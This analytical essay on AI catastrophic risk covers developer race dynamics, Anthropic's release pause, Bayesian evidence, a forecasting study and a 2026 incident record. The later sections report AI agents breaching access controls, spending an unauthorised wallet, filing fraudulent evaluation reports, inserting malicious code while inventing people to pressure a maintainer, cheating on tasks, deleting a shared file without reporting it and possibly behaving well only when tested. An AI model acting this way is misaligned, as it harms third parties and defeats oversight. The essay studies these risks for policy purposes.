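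Whether a developer raises or lowers the total risk depends on its effect on rivals as well as the risk from its own systems. Suppose its systems add one percentage point to the total, and its rivals would pose a 10% risk if it didn't exist. If its example reduces their risk to 8%, the total falls to about 9%. If competition from it raises their risk to 12%, the total rises to about 13%, even though its own systems are the same in both cases.

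Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer, but does concede that being ahead accelerates the field. Williams and Freund offer some independent support for the claim about influence. They count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But that influence can also lead other companies in the wrong direction, and Williams and Freund worry that competitors will treat the end of the pause commitment as permission to weaken their own commitments.

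### Slowing down alone or together

Without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei also announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Other companies keep working in the meantime, and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research.

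The delay therefore gives governments and the public almost no extra time to prepare, but it may still be worthwhile because it could make one powerful model safer. Anthropic gets six more weeks to work on security and alignment before it trains the model, and the rest of the world waits only two or three days longer for whatever benefits advanced AI brings.

The race model helps explain when acting alone works. Suppose enmity is at its maximum, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up is 0.1 ahead of a third team. If all three compete freely, the leader wins with a 70% risk of disaster. If the leader alone insists on complete safety, the runner-up overtakes it. To stay ahead of the third team, the runner-up can then set its safety level no higher than 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. Anthropic feared a similar outcome when it dropped its promise to pause.

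With only two teams, the leader's restraint would have helped. The runner-up would have had nobody behind it and could have won with a safety level of just under 0.7, leaving a risk of about 30%. The collective action argument is therefore strongest when several careless developers are close together, and it gives a leader with a single rival less of an excuse.

A shared rule does better in either case. If the law forbids a safety level below 0.7, the runner-up can't overtake a completely safe leader without breaking the law, so the leader wins and the risk falls to zero. The risk falls this far even though the law requires only 0.7, because the leader can exceed the legal minimum by the size of its lead without losing.

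Amodei now wants legislation with some features of such a rule. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how quickly AI systems could be used to build their successors, perhaps with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop the next one. The government would have power over the pace of the most advanced work. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties, rather than developers, decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

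A national law doesn't bind foreign rivals, which could undercut a company that obeys the law just as they could undercut one that chooses to be careful. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In the race model, both policies affect the leader's limit, g ÷ e, where g is the gap and e is enmity. Export controls may widen the gap, which lets the leader be safer, but they may also increase enmity. If the gap grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's level of safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If negotiations kept enmity at 0.5, the wider gap would raise the level of safety to 0.8.

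## What evidence would tell the competing views apart?

The best policy for a developer depends partly on which of the four positions is right: most of the danger comes from a single decisive failure, most of the danger comes from interactions among many systems, society's defences will keep the danger small, or AI removes more danger than it adds. An observation can help decide between two of these positions only if it is more likely under one than the other.

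### How much an observation should count

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose someone is evenly split between strong defences and dangerous interactions, and watches whether the government passes a binding safety law within a year of a serious AI incident. Suppose also that the chance of such a law is 60% if defences are strong and 20% if interactions are the real danger. Passing the law would then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which would move the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 and raise the person's confidence in strong defences from 50% to 75%. If no law passed within the year, the ratio would be 40% ÷ 80%, or one half, and that confidence would fall from 50%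 to 33%.

Some observations that attract a lot of attention have a ratio close to 1. Supporters of all four positions can expect models to keep improving at programming, so a new record on a programming test hardly favours any of them. Ratios can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent. Two independent observations with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, but two news reports about the same incident still have a combined ratio of 3.

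### Why quiet years prove little

AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe, but few people on any side expected one by now. Suppose one view is that AI carries no risk of catastrophe, and another is that the risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually, as in the earlier example. Five years without a catastrophe are certain on the first view and about 97% likely on the second, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.03. Someone who began evenly split between the two would still give the second view a 49% chance after those five years, and would put the chance of a catastrophe in the next five at 35%.

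Ten quiet years would be better evidence, with a ratio of 3.6. But on the second view, the yearly risk would have passed 50% by then, so this evidence would come rather late.

Counting years without a catastrophe is also the wrong way to measure risk if the danger depends on what AI systems can do. A period without one while systems are weak is evidence only about weak systems, so the count has to start again when a developer releases a much stronger system.

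### What sceptics and worried forecasters chose to watch

We can learn more from events short of catastrophe, especially if people say in advance how they would react to them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

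For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

By the end, both groups could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited how policymakers had begun to respond to AI, so outside events may have influenced them more than the debate did.

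The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. For the best of these, the organisers asked for forecasts of how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The question that most narrowed the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the real world.

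The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23% if it didn't. Most of the expected narrowing of the gap therefore comes from concerned participants lowering their estimates slightly after a few years without the event, rather than from sceptics raising theirs.

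Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If an evaluator found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If none did, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19. Yael thought such a finding fairly likely even in a world that avoids catastrophe, and Yael's answers imply that it is only about 1.5 times as likely in a world that doesn't. Allowing for the chance of each result, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated an expected gap of about 21.5 points, so one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the disagreement.

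The next most useful question of this kind was whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI would fall 100-fold within a month. Both groups would treat that as a sign that AI was improving itself. The question most likely to widen the gap between the groups was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. That would cut the median concerned participant's estimate to 6% and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Some popular topics made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require safety tests before release.

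Deaths caused by AI would have a less predictable effect. If AI killed people in two separate events, with a larger toll in the second, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk to 1.3%. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant would raise theirs to 37%, but in a longer exercise on a similar question, the median fell to 17%. Small groups and differences in wording may explain the reversal. People who had more time to think may also have given more weight to the chance that deaths would make governments act.

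The gap closes so little partly because of arithmetic. As Rosenberg and colleagues point out, someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The study also asked about events one at a time, whereas two independent findings that each multiplied a sceptic's odds by ten would together raise 0.1% to about 9%. Real findings about AI would probably be related, so the second would count for less.

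The main disagreement was also about what happens after 2030, which no earlier event can reveal. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a broad set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

Sceptics generally wanted demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this difference came more from the task than from temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. Events that can test such arguments are therefore especially valuable, and several occurred in 2026.

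### The incident record of 2026

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the owner had in effect abandoned the money. In the 6 October case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

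In these incidents, agents got round obstacles and used other people's resources, as the single-system argument would lead people to expect. But those who trust society's defences can point out that the agents did limited damage, and that OpenAI then blocked live internet access during training and testing and monitored more of its agents' work. The incidents are strong evidence against the view that agents wouldn't behave this way, but much weaker evidence for any one of the four positions over the others.

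Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June. The smaller number since then may reflect slow discovery rather than better conduct. OpenAI learned of three of the four newest cases, all from June, only in August or September. If discovery often takes two or three months, many incidents from late summer would not yet have appeared on a list published in October.

The count also depends on what OpenAI chooses to publish. Its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company didn't disclose this at first because it resembled cases it had already shared. In September, Fortune (2026) reported outside data showing that escaped agents had affected more sites than people had realised. The count can therefore make a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes everything look more dangerous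 than one that does neither.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoids part of this problem in its *Incident Report* by including the number of attempts. AISI reports that it ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such incidents in 44 combined runs, but a true rate of nearly 7% would still produce that result about one time in 20.

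In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, so the figure of nine in 43 is not an estimate for ordinary use.

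Some of the agents also affected each other. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. This fits the interaction view especially well, although Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI systems to cooperate. The agents' influence on each other also means the runs were not independent, so the nine incidents are weaker evidence about how a single agent behaves than nine independent ones would be.

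The follow-up investigation offers evidence on whether different AI systems share the same failures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

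The causes seem similar too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies put much of the blame for their own incidents on mistakes that left agents with internet access and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suggested that OpenAI's automated grading had rewarded undetected cheating during training. If several companies train their models this way, their incidents partly result from one shared flaw, and fixing it could prevent many of them at once.

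### How differently do developers' models behave?

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares models from many developers on the same tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

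Differences this large make the total amount of cheating depend heavily on which models people use. If Astra did 90% of the world's agent work and Gemini 3.8 Flash did the other 10%, agents would cheat in about 7% of tasks, and Flash would do nine tenths of the cheating. Even if Astra never cheated, the total would hardly change. This supports the view that one careful developer can't make the world safe by itself, at least for everyday misconduct.

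The company that made a model is not a reliable guide to how often the model cheats. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less than Flash. The ranking of companies also varies between tests. AISI checked five models for cheating in hacking tests, and *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language article about the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than the two from Anthropic, whereas an OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The tests covered different models and tasks, and AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

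The differences between models may matter less for deliberate misuse. Gray Swan reports that attempts to get past the safeguards against biological weapons succeed 2.9% of the time with Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 24 tries for an even chance of success with Astra and 11 with Neon, which would do little to stop a persistent attacker.

It is uncertain whether cheating on a small task predicts anything worse. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports the argument that it does. Anthropic research cited in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives this argument some experimental support, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

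Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in a repeat of the July exercise. Training may have improved them, or they may have been better at recognising a test. People who fear a single decisive failure expect a capable system with bad goals to behave well under observation, so a low cheating rate would not reassure them much.

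### Predictions and readings

The table sets out what each position would lead people to expect. The predictions are simplified, and supporters of each position differ among themselves.

| What to watch | Single decisive failure | Many interacting systems | Strong defences | AI lowers net risk | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead between top developers | Grows suddenly once AI does most AI research | Stays small | Stays small | No clear prediction | A few months. Slightly against a single decisive failure |
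| Failures shared across models | One system is enough, so overlap matters little | Common, even across companies | Rare enough for one system to catch another's mistakes | No clear prediction | Similar conduct across companies (Järviniemi and colleagues). Favours interacting systems |
| Severity of agent incidents | Mild until a sudden jump | Grows as trouble spreads between systems | Stays limited and falls as companies learn | Stays limited | 19 cases at OpenAI, and ten in AISI's 122 runs, with no catastrophe. Favours none |
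| Conduct of different developers' models | Good test results may hide bad goals | Large gaps last, and the worst models do most harm | Gaps close as buyers and regulators compare models | No clear prediction | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs (Gray Swan). Slightly favours interacting systems |
| Government response to incidents | Too slow to matter | Patchy, because countries fear falling behind | Binding rules follow serious incidents | No clear prediction | One US restriction in June, and gaps in disclosure laws. Favours none |
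| Human influence over major institutions | Intact until a sudden loss | Declines slowly | Holds steady | Holds steady | No direct measurement. Favours none |
| AI's effect on other dangers | Small beside the risk from AI itself | AI makes some of them worse | Little change | Falls by more than AI adds | Forecasts only. Slightly against lower net risk |

Bostrom's estimate that the lead is a few months is weak evidence against a decisive advantage, because even people who expect an intelligence explosion expect the lead to be small before it starts. A better test would be whether the gap widens as AI takes over more of the leading companies' research. If rivals kept pace as that happened, one of the main arguments for the single-failure view would no longer hold.

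The strongest official action so far came on 12 June, when, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. AISI, a British body, was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the suspension had either ended or allowed exceptions by then. The order shows that a government can act quickly, but it came before the July incidents and so can't have been a response to them. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order didn't qualify because Anthropic had already released the models.

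Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the American transparency laws passed by then would not have covered OpenAI's incidents. A law that made companies report such incidents would be modest evidence that defences are strong, and much better evidence if it also led to fewer incidents.

For human influence, the nearest substitute is a forecast about democracy. Only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian on the index the institute uses. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest will be authoritarian by 2040. Even an accurate count would miss much of gradual disempowerment, because people can lose influence while fair elections continue.

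The evidence on whether AI reduces other dangers is also indirect. The panel's forecasts did not suggest a large protective effect, but they are opinions about what AI might prevent, not observations of catastrophes it has prevented. The rise in recorded software vulnerabilities doesn't settle the question either.

### Measurements nobody makes yet

Nobody publishes incident rates per unit of use for all the main developers. Suppose one company reports 19 incidents in ten million hours of agent work and another reports five in 100,000 hours. The second company reports fewer incidents, but its rate is about 26 times as high. Comparing the companies would require a shared definition of an incident, usage figures, and outside auditors who checked a random sample of each company's records. OpenAI said in a statement on X, quoted by Calcalist, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting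 misalignment in training, testing and use.

Larger counts don't solve this problem. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found 698 incidents among more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on the social network X. Incidents rose 4.9-fold over six months, but if people used agents five times as much by the end of that period, the rate per use may not have risen. People are also more likely to share a strange conversation than an ordinary one.

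Researchers also haven't measured how often different companies' agents fail together in actual use, and they can't work this out from each model's average failure rate. They could measure it by giving many models the same unusual situation and recording which ones fail, then repeating the test with the mixtures of models that hospitals, banks and power companies use.

No one regularly measures how far one developer's unreleased models are ahead of another's, although a decisive advantage would probably appear there first. No one tracks what share of important decisions in companies and governments AI makes, or how often people successfully overrule it. If people overruled AI less often, it might be because its decisions had improved or because people had stopped checking them. Auditors could tell which by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

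The most useful missing evidence may be how the frequency of incidents changes with their severity. A failure that happens once in a million runs is almost impossible to study directly, since even three million runs would have about a 5% chance of not producing one. But if all developers graded incidents on one scale, and each step up in severity were reliably ten times rarer, researchers could estimate the frequency of severe failures from that of minor ones. Supporters of the single-system argument would object that the worst failure will come from a more capable kind of system than any in the record. They could make that objection testable by predicting the level of capability at which the pattern should stop holding.
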